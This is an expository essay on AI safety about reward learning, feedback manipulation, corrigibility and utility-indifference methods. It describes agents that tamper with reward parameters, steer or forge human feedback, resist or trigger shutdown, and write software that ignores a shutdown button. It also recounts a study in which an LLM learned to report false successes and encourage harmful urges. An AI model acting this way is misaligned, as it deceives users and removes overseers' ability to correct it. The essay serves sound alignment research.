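# Agents that do not manipulate reward feedback, and whether they still protect it and ask for it

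## Learning a reward from people, and what is wanted of the agent

Reward learning is a family of methods in which an AI system infers its goal from people's judgements, so its designers need not specify the goal in full beforehand. The judgements may be ratings, corrections, demonstrations or answers to questions. If the system keeps learning while it acts, its actions can affect the judgements, and a capable system might score better by influencing people than by doing the task. One response is to make the system indifferent, which means designing its objective so that the system neither gains nor loses when its goal becomes more or less likely to change. But people also need to correct the system later, and an indifferent system may have no reason to ask them anything or to keep their means of correction working.

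### Agents and rewards

The systems in question are agents in the sense of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. At each time step an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that takes the agent from what it has observed to its next action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward,

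$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m \mid \pi\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $m$ is the number of steps, and the expectation averages over everything that chance might do while the agent follows $\pi$. Offered a sure reward of 3 or an even chance of 10 and nothing, such an agent gambles, because the gamble is worth 5 on average.

This definition does not require the reward numbers to reflect what anybody wanted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the implemented reward, which the agent's system computes at a given time, from the intended reward, which its designers or users want it to pursue. The two can easily differ. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical cycle in which a programmer starts with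 a simple proxy, the agent finds behaviour that scores well on it without doing what the programmer intended, and the programmer adds a requirement. Then the cycle repeats. Learning the reward from people is meant to shorten this process, especially if a person stays involved and can correct the reward when the agent discovers an exploit.

Designers could still gather all the judgements first, train the agent and then freeze it. Many systems work that way. The case against freezing is that the world changes and people change their minds. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list shifting priorities, new regulations and updated safety constraints among the reasons for an agent to keep learning after release. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a model, collect programmers' responses to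 its suggestions and train on them, repeating the cycle every one and a half to two hours. The tool came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Personal assistants are moving the same way. The assistant in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an explicit estimate of its user's preferences, acts on it and revises it from feedback, for instance when the user's favourite drink has changed. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers users who judge only one delivered result per task. The assistant makes further attempts in saved copies of the task and grades them itself, using the user's judgement as a reference point. A misleading judgement could therefore also affect how the assistant grades its other attempts.

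These systems use feedback differently. When a programmer accepts a Cursor suggestion, the acceptance is itself the reward, so an acceptance won by a trick earns as much as any other. For the personalised assistant, what the user says is evidence about a preference the user has whether or not they report it, and a false report would make the assistant's estimate of that preference worse. Whether a worse estimate would lower the assistant's reward depends on what its designers have set it to maximise.

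### How feedback becomes a target

The feedback channel is the whole route by which people's judgements reach the agent and set or change its reward. It includes the people themselves, their messages, and the hardware and code that carry those messages, all of which are part of the world the agent acts in. An agent has an incentive (the literature also speaks of an instrumental goal) to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises the quantity it maximises. Armstrong and colleagues observe that when an agent learns its reward and maximises it at the same time, the human's feedback becomes a target of optimisation. They give the example of an algorithm that has to ask a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, which gives it a reason to tell the user the password.

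An agent manipulates feedback when it acts on the feedback channel in order to change which reward it learns, rather than to find out which reward is right. The definition has to include the purpose because an honest question also changes what the person says and what the agent then learns. Armstrong and colleagues replace the purpose with conditions on the learning process. They call the process unriggable if no policy changes the expected learned reward, and uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts the agent can discover but not alter.

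Language models have already shown the effect in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a safety-trained version of Llama 3 on ratings of its answers from other language models playing users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the tool and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned an error. Within a few rounds, the model was reporting successful bookings or asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users talked about harmful urges, and only some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

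The users were artificial, and Williams and colleagues do not claim that most real people rate answers this way. Their argument requires only that a small minority do. The results of the attempted fixes are perhaps more worrying. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

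A real but less clear-cut case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes together had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check, so the ratings were probably one cause among several. This could have happened without any planning by the model, because training favours whatever earns approval, and a policy can exploit its raters without reasoning about them.

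### Five demands

What, then, do designers want from an agent that learns its reward while it acts? At least the following:

1. It does not steer the feedback, for example towards a reward that is easier to earn.
2. It does not block the feedback, whether by avoiding the person who would correct it or by disabling the off switch.
3. It protects the channel from damage, and repairs it or reports the fault when something breaks.
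4. It asks informative questions, meaning questions whose answers could change what it does.
5. Any successor or subsystem that it builds is open to correction as well.

The agent should have no incentive for steering or blocking. It does need an incentive to make repairs, ask questions and build correctable successors, because these take effort and a reward maximiser makes an effort only when it expects more reward. A design could remove all incentive for steering and blocking and still do nothing to encourage the other three.

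The standard definition of corrigibility, from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), includes both sorts of demand. A corrigible agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notify the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be corrigible too. An agent needs a positive motive to repair a button, but not to tolerate correction or refrain from deceit. The definition does not mention asking good questions. That demand comes from reward learning itself, since an agent that never asks may keep pursuing the wrong thing even when its feedback channel works perfectly.

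An ordinary reward maximiser does not meet this definition by default. Suppose an agent maximises a function $U$ and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise $U^*$. The agent compares its options by $U$, and a change to $U^*$ would usually lead to outcomes that score worse by $U$. It therefore has an incentive to prevent the change, even though it knows what the programmers intended.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix of penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have an incentive to influence the programmers in ways the penalty's wording does not cover. They compare this fix to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. Their argument concerns very capable agents, and a penalty may work well enough for a weak one. But the argument explains why so much of the work on this problem tries to change what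 the agent stands to gain and relies less on prohibitions.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that shows some of these incentives. Each node stands for a variable. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards, and circles are all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

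An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The agent must be able to affect the variable, and the variable must be able to affect the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this precise for a single decision. Imagine that the agent could choose an action for its effect on a variable $X$ alone, leaving the action's other effects as they were. If that choice would alter expected reward under every optimal policy, the agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive on $X$. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

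$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may earn more by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to cause them. The incentive returns if the preference model picks up the effects of earlier posts.

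The value of information from observing $X$ is the best expected reward an agent can reach when it observes $X$ before acting, minus the best it can reach without observing $X$. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later choices, the variable can affect the reward only by changing what the agent does. The agent can then gain from influencing the variable only by making it more informative about something else.

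*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with software that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories a person should eat. Making the person more active would improve their fitness directly. Upgrading the tracker's firmware would not itself make the person fitter, but it would make the step count a better guide to activity and so improve the recommendation. Refining an estimate of walking distance that the software derives from the step count would not help, because the estimate contains no information beyond the count itself.

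Designers would like feedback to play the same role as the step count, with a person's message affecting the reward only through what the agent does after hearing it. The agent then could not gain from a message just because it was comforting, but it might gain from a clearer one. That would give it a reason to ask questions and to fix a noisy channel.

The word "may" is needed because a diagram can establish only that an incentive is absent. An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, not that it does, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The method therefore suits the demands about steering and blocking much better than the rest. If the diagram is accurate, a missing path proves that the agent has no incentive to steer. An incentive to make repairs or ask questions requires a path, but numbers are also needed to determine whether the incentive exists and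 how strong it is.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use one small example throughout their work on reward tampering. An agent moves about a grid that contains rocks, a diamond and a goal area, and it pushes objects by walking into them. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to the goal area. Two numbers, which the grid itself stores, fix the implemented reward at each step:

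$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

At the start the reward parameters are set wrongly, so rocks earn more reward than diamonds. Three special tiles can change the parameters. One is the user, and when the agent visits it, the diamond parameter becomes +1 and the rock parameter −1, as intended. Each of the other two tiles is a parameter that flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The user tile is next to the agent's starting place, but the agent can walk around it. The designers are counting on the agent not to avoid the user and to keep off the parameter tiles.

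In the diagram for this problem, the agent's action affects reward through the objects' positions, as the designers intended, and also through the parameters. The second route counts as tampering only under the designers' interpretation. An agent that maximises observed reward treats a parameter tile like any other square that can increase that reward. The grid is a fair test of steering and of avoiding correction, but it cannot test whether an agent would look after a channel or its successors, because the grid has no channel that can break and no successors to build.

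The optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects all the rocks and diamonds. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If it had accepted the user's correction and delivered only the diamond, the observed and intended rewards would both have been 1. Even after it meets the user and is corrected, the agent only needs to step on the rock tile to set both parameters back to +1.

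## Why one change can remove both incentives

A user's advice is useful to an agent that is unsure of its own goal, unlike the agent in the grid, which maximised whatever reward it observed. Stuart Armstrong, the first author of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, uses a single graph to analyse such an agent in *Learning values versus indifference* (2017). He argues that uncertainty about the goal gives the agent a reason both to learn and to interfere with what it learns, and that making the agent indifferent removes both reasons.

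### What an answer is worth

The agent maximises a number called its utility, and it knows that the right utility function is either $v$ or $w$. It gives $v$ probability $p$ and $w$ probability $1-p$. It can pursue either one, and Armstrong chose these payoffs for illustration:

| | if $v$ is right | if $w$ is right |
|---|---|---|
| pursue $v$ | 1 | −0.5 |
| pursue $w$ | −2 | 3 |

The agent's expected utility depends on $p$, which is 0 when the agent is certain of $w$ and 1 when it is certain of $v$. Pursuing $w$ gives the line $3-5p$, which falls from 3 to −2. Pursuing $v$ gives the line $1.5p-0.5$, which rises from −0.5 to 1. If someone tells the agent the truth before it acts, it gets 3 when $w$ is right and 1 when $v$ is right, so it expects $3-2p$. This third line meets the $w$ line at $p=0$ and the $v$ line at $p=1$, and it is above both in between.

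At $p=0.5$, pursuing $w$ is worth 0.5 and pursuing $v$ is worth 0.25, so an agent that has to act now pursues $w$ and expects 0.5. If it can learn the truth before acting, it expects 2, so learning the truth is worth 1.5 to it.

Let $f(p)$ be the highest value the agent can expect at belief $p$ without learning more. With only these two plans, $f$ follows the falling line until $p = 7/13$ (about 0.54) and the climbing line after that. Other plans can raise $f$. A compromise worth 0.8 under either utility would raise $f(0.5)$ to 0.8 and reduce the value of learning the truth to 1.2. Armstrong therefore draws $f$ as a convex curve inside the triangle formed by the three lines.

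For any number of plans, $f$ is convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points of the curve never passes below it. Armstrong's proof takes three beliefs $p_1<p_2<p_3$ and an agent that holds $p_2$. Suppose the agent is about to receive evidence that will move its belief down to $p_1$ with probability $(p_3-p_2)/(p_3-p_1)$ and otherwise up to $p_3$. The average of these later beliefs is $p_2$, which is consistent with the agent's present belief. Its expected utility once it has the evidence is the height, at $p_2$, of the straight line joining the points of the curve at $p_1$ and $p_3$. The agent could ignore the evidence and act as it would have without it, so that height is at least $f(p_2)$.

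Another proof that $f$ is convex does not assume that information cannot hurt. The expected utility of any fixed plan is a straight line in $p$, and $f$ is at every point the highest of those lines, so it is convex. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives this proof for any number of hypotheses and deduces that more informative evidence never lowers expected value. In *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026), a decision-maker values information at least as much after taking on a second, separate decision that depends on the same unknown. By this reasoning, an assistant with years of work ahead of it should care more about getting its goal right than one with a single task.

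Information can still have zero value. The agent at $p = 0.5$ pursues $w$, and keeps doing so until $p$ passes 7/13. A question that would move $p$ to 0.48 or 0.52 has no value to the agent, because it would pursue $w$ either way, while a question that would move $p$ to 0.4 or 0.6 is worth 0.2. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives the general condition for information to have positive value, and also conditions under which the marginal value of the first small amount of information is zero.

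So this agent has a reason to ask informative questions and to maintain the channel to its programmers. It gets 0.5 if the channel breaks permanently and expects 2 if the channel works, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to repair the channel.

### When the answer decides what is right

The ends of the curve are unequal, at 3 for $w$ and 1 for $v$, and an agent that could choose which utility turned out to be right would choose $w$. It has that choice when the answer itself settles the matter, as a programmer's acceptance does for Cursor's code-completion tool. Armstrong's example is an agent that asks people whether it should make cakes ($v$) or cause deaths ($w$), with the utility

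$$U = v\,I_{\text{cake}} + w\,I_{\text{death}}.$$

Here $I_{\text{cake}}$ equals 1 if the human answers "cake" and 0 otherwise, and $I_{\text{death}}$ does the same for "death". With the payoffs above, an honest question is worth 2 to this agent and a guaranteed answer of "death" is worth 3, so it will try to get that answer.

The example comes from Armstrong's earlier post *Cake, or death!*, in which an agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. One utility function counts cakes and the other counts deaths, and the agent can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is correct. In a naive version, the agent scores every outcome by its current 50-50 mixture of the two functions. A cake then counts for 0.5 and three deaths for 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing the deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

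Armstrong corrects this by having the agent score each outcome with the utility that will be right in that outcome. Asking now has an expected utility of $(1+3)/2 = 2$, so the agent asks. But if it works out beforehand that the programmer will say "cake", asking has an expected utility of only 1, while causing three deaths without asking still has 1.5, so the agent avoids asking.

One reader of the post objected that an agent that can foresee the answer already has the evidence the answer would provide, and that the puzzle disappears if a "possible world" includes what the programmer would say to any question, asked or not. That seems right for an agent built that way. Armstrong's agent changes its mind when it hears an answer but not when it predicts one, and Armstrong himself blames that rule. How badly the agent behaves also depends on the penalty for being wrong. In the later post, the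 penalty for wrongly pursuing $w$ is 2, and an agent that foresaw the answer "$v$" would still ask, because asking is worth 1 to it and not asking is worth 0.5.

An agent can also steer feedback without making anyone lie. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes 100 people called Harry, who all answer "cake", and one called Gertrude, who answers "death". The agent chooses whom to ask. It is also incubating the next generation of 1,000 people and chooses the proportion of Harrys and Gertrudes. Deaths are easier to produce than cakes, so the agent could ask Gertrude or make all 1,000 new people Gertrudes, and it would get a sincere answer either way.

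### Splitting the gain in two

Both motives come from the same curve, and a line of algebra separates them. The identity below is not in Armstrong's post. Let $P'$ be the belief the agent will hold after it has done something to the feedback channel and heard the result. Adding and subtracting $f(\mathbb{E}P')$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}f(P') - f(p) = \big[\mathbb{E}f(P') - f(\mathbb{E}P')\big] + \big[f(\mathbb{E}P') - f(p)\big].$$

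The first bracket is what the agent gains because its later belief will be spread out around the average. Because $f$ is convex, this can't be negative. It is the information part. The second bracket is what the agent gains by moving the average itself, which is the steering part, and it can have either sign. For an agent at $p=0.5$ with the two plans above, and with every answer taken as final, the split comes out as follows:

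| What the agent does | Average later belief in $v$ | Information | Steering | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Forces the answer "$w$" | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forces the answer "$v$" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressures the person, who then says "$w$" 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Pressure destroys more than half of the information, but the agent still does better than it would by asking honestly. Even forcing the answer that earns less reward is better for the agent than acting while unsure.

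Armstrong makes a similar distinction with a coin in *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020). Someone has tossed a coin, and the result decides which of two reward functions the agent should follow. If the agent looks, it will become certain of one reward function, but before it looks, each is equally likely. Looking therefore reduces the variance of its belief without changing the expected mean. If the agent can also turn the coin over, it can set that mean to any value it chooses.

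### Flattening the curve

Designers can remove the steering part by changing either the agent's payoffs or its beliefs. Compensation changes the payoffs. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already proposed an indifferent agent as the cure for manipulated learning, and *Proper value learning through indifference* describes how designers can compensate such an agent in utility for a change of goal. In this example, the agent expects a utility of 0.5 before it hears an answer. If the answer is "$w$", its expected utility rises to 3 and the designers subtract 2.5. If the answer is "$v$", its expected utility rises to 1 and they subtract 0.5. The agent therefore expects 0.5 whatever it comes to believe.

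The curve is now flat, so both brackets are zero for every possible $P'$. The agent gains nothing by forcing an answer, asking for one, or repairing a broken channel to its programmers. If the repair takes any effort, the agent will leave the channel broken. This is Armstrong's conclusion about indifference.

Could a cleverer schedule of payments keep the good half? Not if a forged answer moves the agent's belief just as an honest one would. A complete and honest answer will turn out to be "$w$" with probability $1-p$ and "$v$" with probability $p$, so its value is

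$$(1-p)\,[f(0)-f(p)] + p\,[f(1)-f(p)],$$

which is the weighted average of what the two forgeries would gain. Half of 2.5 plus half of 0.5 is the 1.5 found earlier. If the payments ensure that neither forgery gains anything, the honest answer can't gain anything either, and a partial answer is never worth more than a complete one.

### Matching the ends

Armstrong considered a compromise in which the payments could level only the two ends of the curve and leave the sag in the middle. The agent would then have no preferred answer but would still want to learn. In the example, this means adding 2 to $v$. Pursuing $v$ when it is right then yields 3, and pursuing $w$ when $v$ is right yields 0, so both ends of the curve are at 3. At $p=0.5$, pursuing $w$ is worth 1.5 and pursuing $v$ is worth 1.25, so $f(0.5)=1.5$.

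An honest answer takes the agent from 1.5 to 3, but so does a forged "$w$" or a forged "$v$". The agent therefore has an incentive to become certain, whether or not the answer is true. If the programmer needs an hour to think and a forgery takes a second, the agent will forge the answer. Armstrong writes that the idea seemed to have a lot of problems and that he couldn't get it to work.

A commenter under the post asked why designers shouldn't normalise the rewards, so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0 under each. With only the two plans available, being right would then be worth 1 and being wrong 0, which makes $f(0.5)=0.5$. Any answer, honest or forged, would gain the agent 0.5, so the same problem returns. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter raised another difficulty. An agent's prospects depend on the situation it has got itself into as well as on the rules of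 its environment, so goals that match at the start may not stay matched. An agent that has spent its whole budget on ovens can do more for cake than for death, so it would prefer the answer to be "cake".

### Working on the belief instead

Other commenters thought the mistake came earlier. One argued that the agent manipulates people only because it treats their word as the truth when it should treat it as evidence. An agent that learns about morality from button presses will press the buttons itself if it thinks the buttons are morality, but not if it models morality as one of several causes of the presses. The commenter acknowledged that nobody knows how to write down the model such an agent would need. Another commenter suggested that programmers fix the agent's starting probabilities over values independently of anything it does, and rule out actions that would bias the evidence.

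Proposals of this kind restrict $P'$ without changing $f$. If the learning process is unriggable, $\mathbb{E}P' = p$ whatever the agent does, so the second bracket becomes $f(p)-f(p)=0$ and the first is unchanged. An agent that knows it forced the answer "$w$" learns nothing from hearing it, so its probability stays at 0.5. The loss of both incentives therefore comes from changing the payoffs, and a design that prevents manipulation in some other way need not cause it.

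Armstrong tried to build the restriction in directly in *The best value indifference method so far*. His method calculates how far an action would shift the agent's belief on average, then adds the opposite correction. Forcing "$w$" shifts the belief from 0.5 to 0, and the correction returns it to 0.5, so the agent gains nothing. An honest question doesn't shift the belief on average, so it needs no correction and keeps its full value of 1.5.

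The case of the pressured person is harder, because the correction is 0.3, and adding 0.3 to a belief of 1 gives more than 1, which can't be a probability. In such cases the method picks the closest permissible beliefs that average 0.5. Here those are 0.375 after "$w$" and 1 after "$v$", and the gain from pressure falls from 2.1 to 0.6, well below the gain from asking honestly. The drawback is that an agent that has biased its own learning no longer exactly follows the reward people tell it to follow, and Armstrong concedes that the mismatch can accumulate.

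Keeping the average belief fixed still doesn't make the agent care about the truth. Suppose the agent gets the person to answer by tossing a coin. If the agent starts at $p=0.5$, its average belief stays there, but it ends up certain and gains the full 1.5. This whole gain falls in the information bracket, although the answer carries no information about what anyone wants. The bracket measures how certain the agent becomes, which is useful to people only if the belief is about what they want.

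*Reward function learning the learning process* describes a household robot that doesn't know whether to cook or to wash. It can ask an adult, or an infant who answers at random, and its learning rule accepts whichever answer it hears first. The rule is unriggable, yet the robot asks the infant because the infant is one square closer. According to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, rules like this generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. For instance, if the robot already knew what the adult would say, visiting the adult would shift its belief in a predictable direction.

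Whether this worry is realistic depends on the model that designers give the agent, and the participants in an exchange headed *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* disagree about that. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a machine and a person share a reward that only the person knows. Their example is a robot that doesn't know whether to deliver to someone's home or office, and the office trip uses more energy. If "home" is the right answer whenever the human says it is, the robot will make the human say "home" to save energy.

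One participant replied that nobody would sensibly write such a model. In the natural model, people's preferences exist before the robot acts and cause what they say. A robot that recognizes its influence on someone's words will then discount them, and one that doesn't recognize its influence has no reason to exert it. The participant could not construct a Bayesian agent that would deliberately influence what people say without discounting it.

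The other side answered that no good model of this kind was available, and that simple ones introduce errors of their own. If an agent assumes people are perfectly rational, and someone it is holding at gunpoint reports being maximally happy, it will conclude that people enjoy being threatened. Although the result is much the same for the person being threatened, this is strictly an error rather than steering, because a Bayesian agent that could foresee the report would have held the same belief before it picked up the gun.

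## Indifference by compensation

Compensation changes only the agent's payoffs, so it needs no model of how people's words relate to what they want. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), in which an explosion served as the correction.

### The detonator

Suppose someone is ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it did anything else suspicious. But if the AI valued an explosion exactly as much as getting its way, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plans, and it would probably leave the detonator alone.

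Armstrong makes the AI indifferent to the explosion by adjusting its utility relative to what the AI would expect without one. Designers can't just pick a fixed utility for the explosion, because they would need to know what the AI expects to get by misbehaving. In Armstrong's method, the detonation signal passes through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always lets it through. The method groups possible worlds by their history up to that event. Within each group, it adjusts the utility of every world where the signal gets through, subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where the signal fails. The AI then expects the same utility whether or not the signal gets through, and the designers don't have to understand the utility function they are adjusting.

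The AI should be unable to influence or foresee the event. If the AI worked out that the signal was certain to get through, the calculation would need the average utility of worlds that could not occur, which means dividing zero by zero.

In 2015 Armstrong wrote that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button's setup and may dismantle it for raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with "more active measures".

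### Two utilities and a balancing term

Soares and colleagues study the idea in a three-step model. The agent takes a first action $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ from which it learns whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action $a_2$. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal utility $U_N$ is their first attempt at saying what they want done, and they don't trust it. The correction utility $U_S$ rewards the agent for shutting down properly.

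The obvious combination, which uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If the agent expects less utility from a shutdown than from carrying on, it will use resources to prevent a press, and if it expects more, it will use resources to cause one, perhaps by doing something alarming enough that the programmers press the button. Setting the two expected utilities equal at the start doesn't help for long, because the agent's circumstances can change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery can do much more for $U_N$ than before, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

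So the balance has to move with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues use a variation on Armstrong's method:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The term $f(a_1)$ is the compensatory reward. Its first part is a bonus that replaces what the agent would have achieved without the press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. Its second part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from $U_S$, so it has no reason to cause one either. Substituting $f$ into the second line of the definition gives

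$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{press};a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]+f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1].$$

Without a press, $U$ is simply $U_N$, so the agent expects the same amount in that case too. The probability of a press therefore drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1].$$

The agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of $U_N$ would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues prove this in their Theorems 4 and 5. If someone does press the button, the agent still chooses its second action to maximise $U_S$, because that action cannot change $f$.

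*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. The player divides \$100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one, so the player should put all the money in the red box. The player then doesn't care how the coin lands, but also doesn't care what goes into the blue box.

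An alternative to indifference is to make the agent believe that nobody will press the button. Armstrong objected that this belief is hard to define in basic terms and that false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. An indifferent agent has true beliefs. It knows that a press may be likely but gains nothing by using that knowledge. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* replied that the agent will behave just as oddly either way, which seems right as far as behaviour goes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a version of this equivalence for events whose probability the agent cannot affect. For example, an agent whose reward is a fixed constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, as it would if it thought heads impossible.

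### A gain of 0.01 against a loss of 1,000

The agent's first choice no longer depends on $U_S$. Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues shows that if one first action is even slightly better than another under the normal utility, the agent takes it, however much worse it is under the correction utility.

Their example is an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machines come safely to a halt when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power. Suppose the extra work costs 0.01 in normal utility, and that machines which ignore the button would cost 1,000 in correction utility:

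| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10.00 | 10.01 |
| Correction utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation $f$ | 10.00 | 1,010.01 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10.00 | 10.01 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. This leaves it better off by 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, because the compensation grows enough to cover the whole loss. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, credits this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein and applies it to the agent's own code. An agent that can modify itself will not keep its shutdown function, because the compensation also covers the loss from the disaster that follows when the function is removed.

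Without compensation, the agent would make the machines obey if the chance of a press were above about one in 100,000, because the expected loss would then outweigh the 0.01. But it would also have a reason to keep people away from the button, since it gets 10 if nobody presses and 0 if somebody does. Compensation removes both motives because both depend on a press making a difference to the agent.

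Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. That is hard to reconcile with a footnote in Armstrong's 2015 paper. The open problems listed there, which a "small tweak" might resolve, include subagents that lack the correction mechanism and an agent with no motive to preserve the mechanism in itself.

It is also unclear how much an agent should sacrifice to stay correctable. Soares and colleagues want the agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands and otherwise to maximise $U_N$. They admit that these demands conflict, since an agent that gives up some $U_N$ for obedient successors is not acting precisely like a maximiser of $U_N$. Telling it to preserve shutdown above all else would be no better, since it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut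 down.

### When the correction is a new reward

The algebra doesn't depend on the correction being a shutdown. "Somebody presses the button" can equally mean "the user revises the reward", with $U_S$ as the utility the agent will have afterwards. Armstrong made this change in 2015. When an agent with utility $u$ receives an instruction to adopt $v$, its total utility becomes

$$v-\mathbb{E}[v\mid u\to v]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid u\to u],$$

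plus any constants left over from earlier changes. Here $u\to v$ means that the instruction takes effect, and $u\to u$ means that it fails, for which the design leaves a tiny chance.

Armstrong proves that this agent pursues $u$ until the change and $v$ afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking the change, hastening it or choosing a different new utility. It also doesn't plan for the change. Suppose it can have 5 units of $u$ today or 6 next week, and knows its utility will change in between. It waits for the 6, but by next week it has a different goal and doesn't collect them. It will also give up anything it may value later for a small gain now. Armstrong calls this a feature of the setup because indifference requires it, but grants that it may be undesirable.

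Like the agent with the flattened curve, this agent won't put effort into questions or repairs that matter only if a revision follows. It will still ask about facts that help with its present reward, such as where the diamond is.

The agent will fix a broken line to its user if the line also carries something useful for the present task, such as deliveries or passwords. It won't spend resources to cut a working line, but if it needs the copper, it has no reason to spare that line in particular. Recent work on shutdown doesn't always address the demand that agents make repairs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), for example, treats the repair and preservation of safety measures as beyond its scope and focuses on whether agents comply with requests to shut down.

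The agent also has no motive to keep the user informed. Suppose a user is about to revise the reward because of a misunderstanding that one sentence would clear up. The agent would gain nothing from a better revision, so it won't interrupt its work to write that sentence. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise finds that agents with utility indifference need not have an incentive to make sure they receive the correct instruction, preserve equipment that only a shutdown would use, or avoid creating subagents that nobody can correct.

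Carey and Everitt prove that the method can produce an agent that shuts down when it should, but they assume most of what the method itself does not provide. One assumption is that when the agent does what is best for its normal task, people will still ask for a shutdown every time they need one. Another is that the agent will still be able to comply, whatever it did earlier for that task. The heavy machinery example violates this second assumption.

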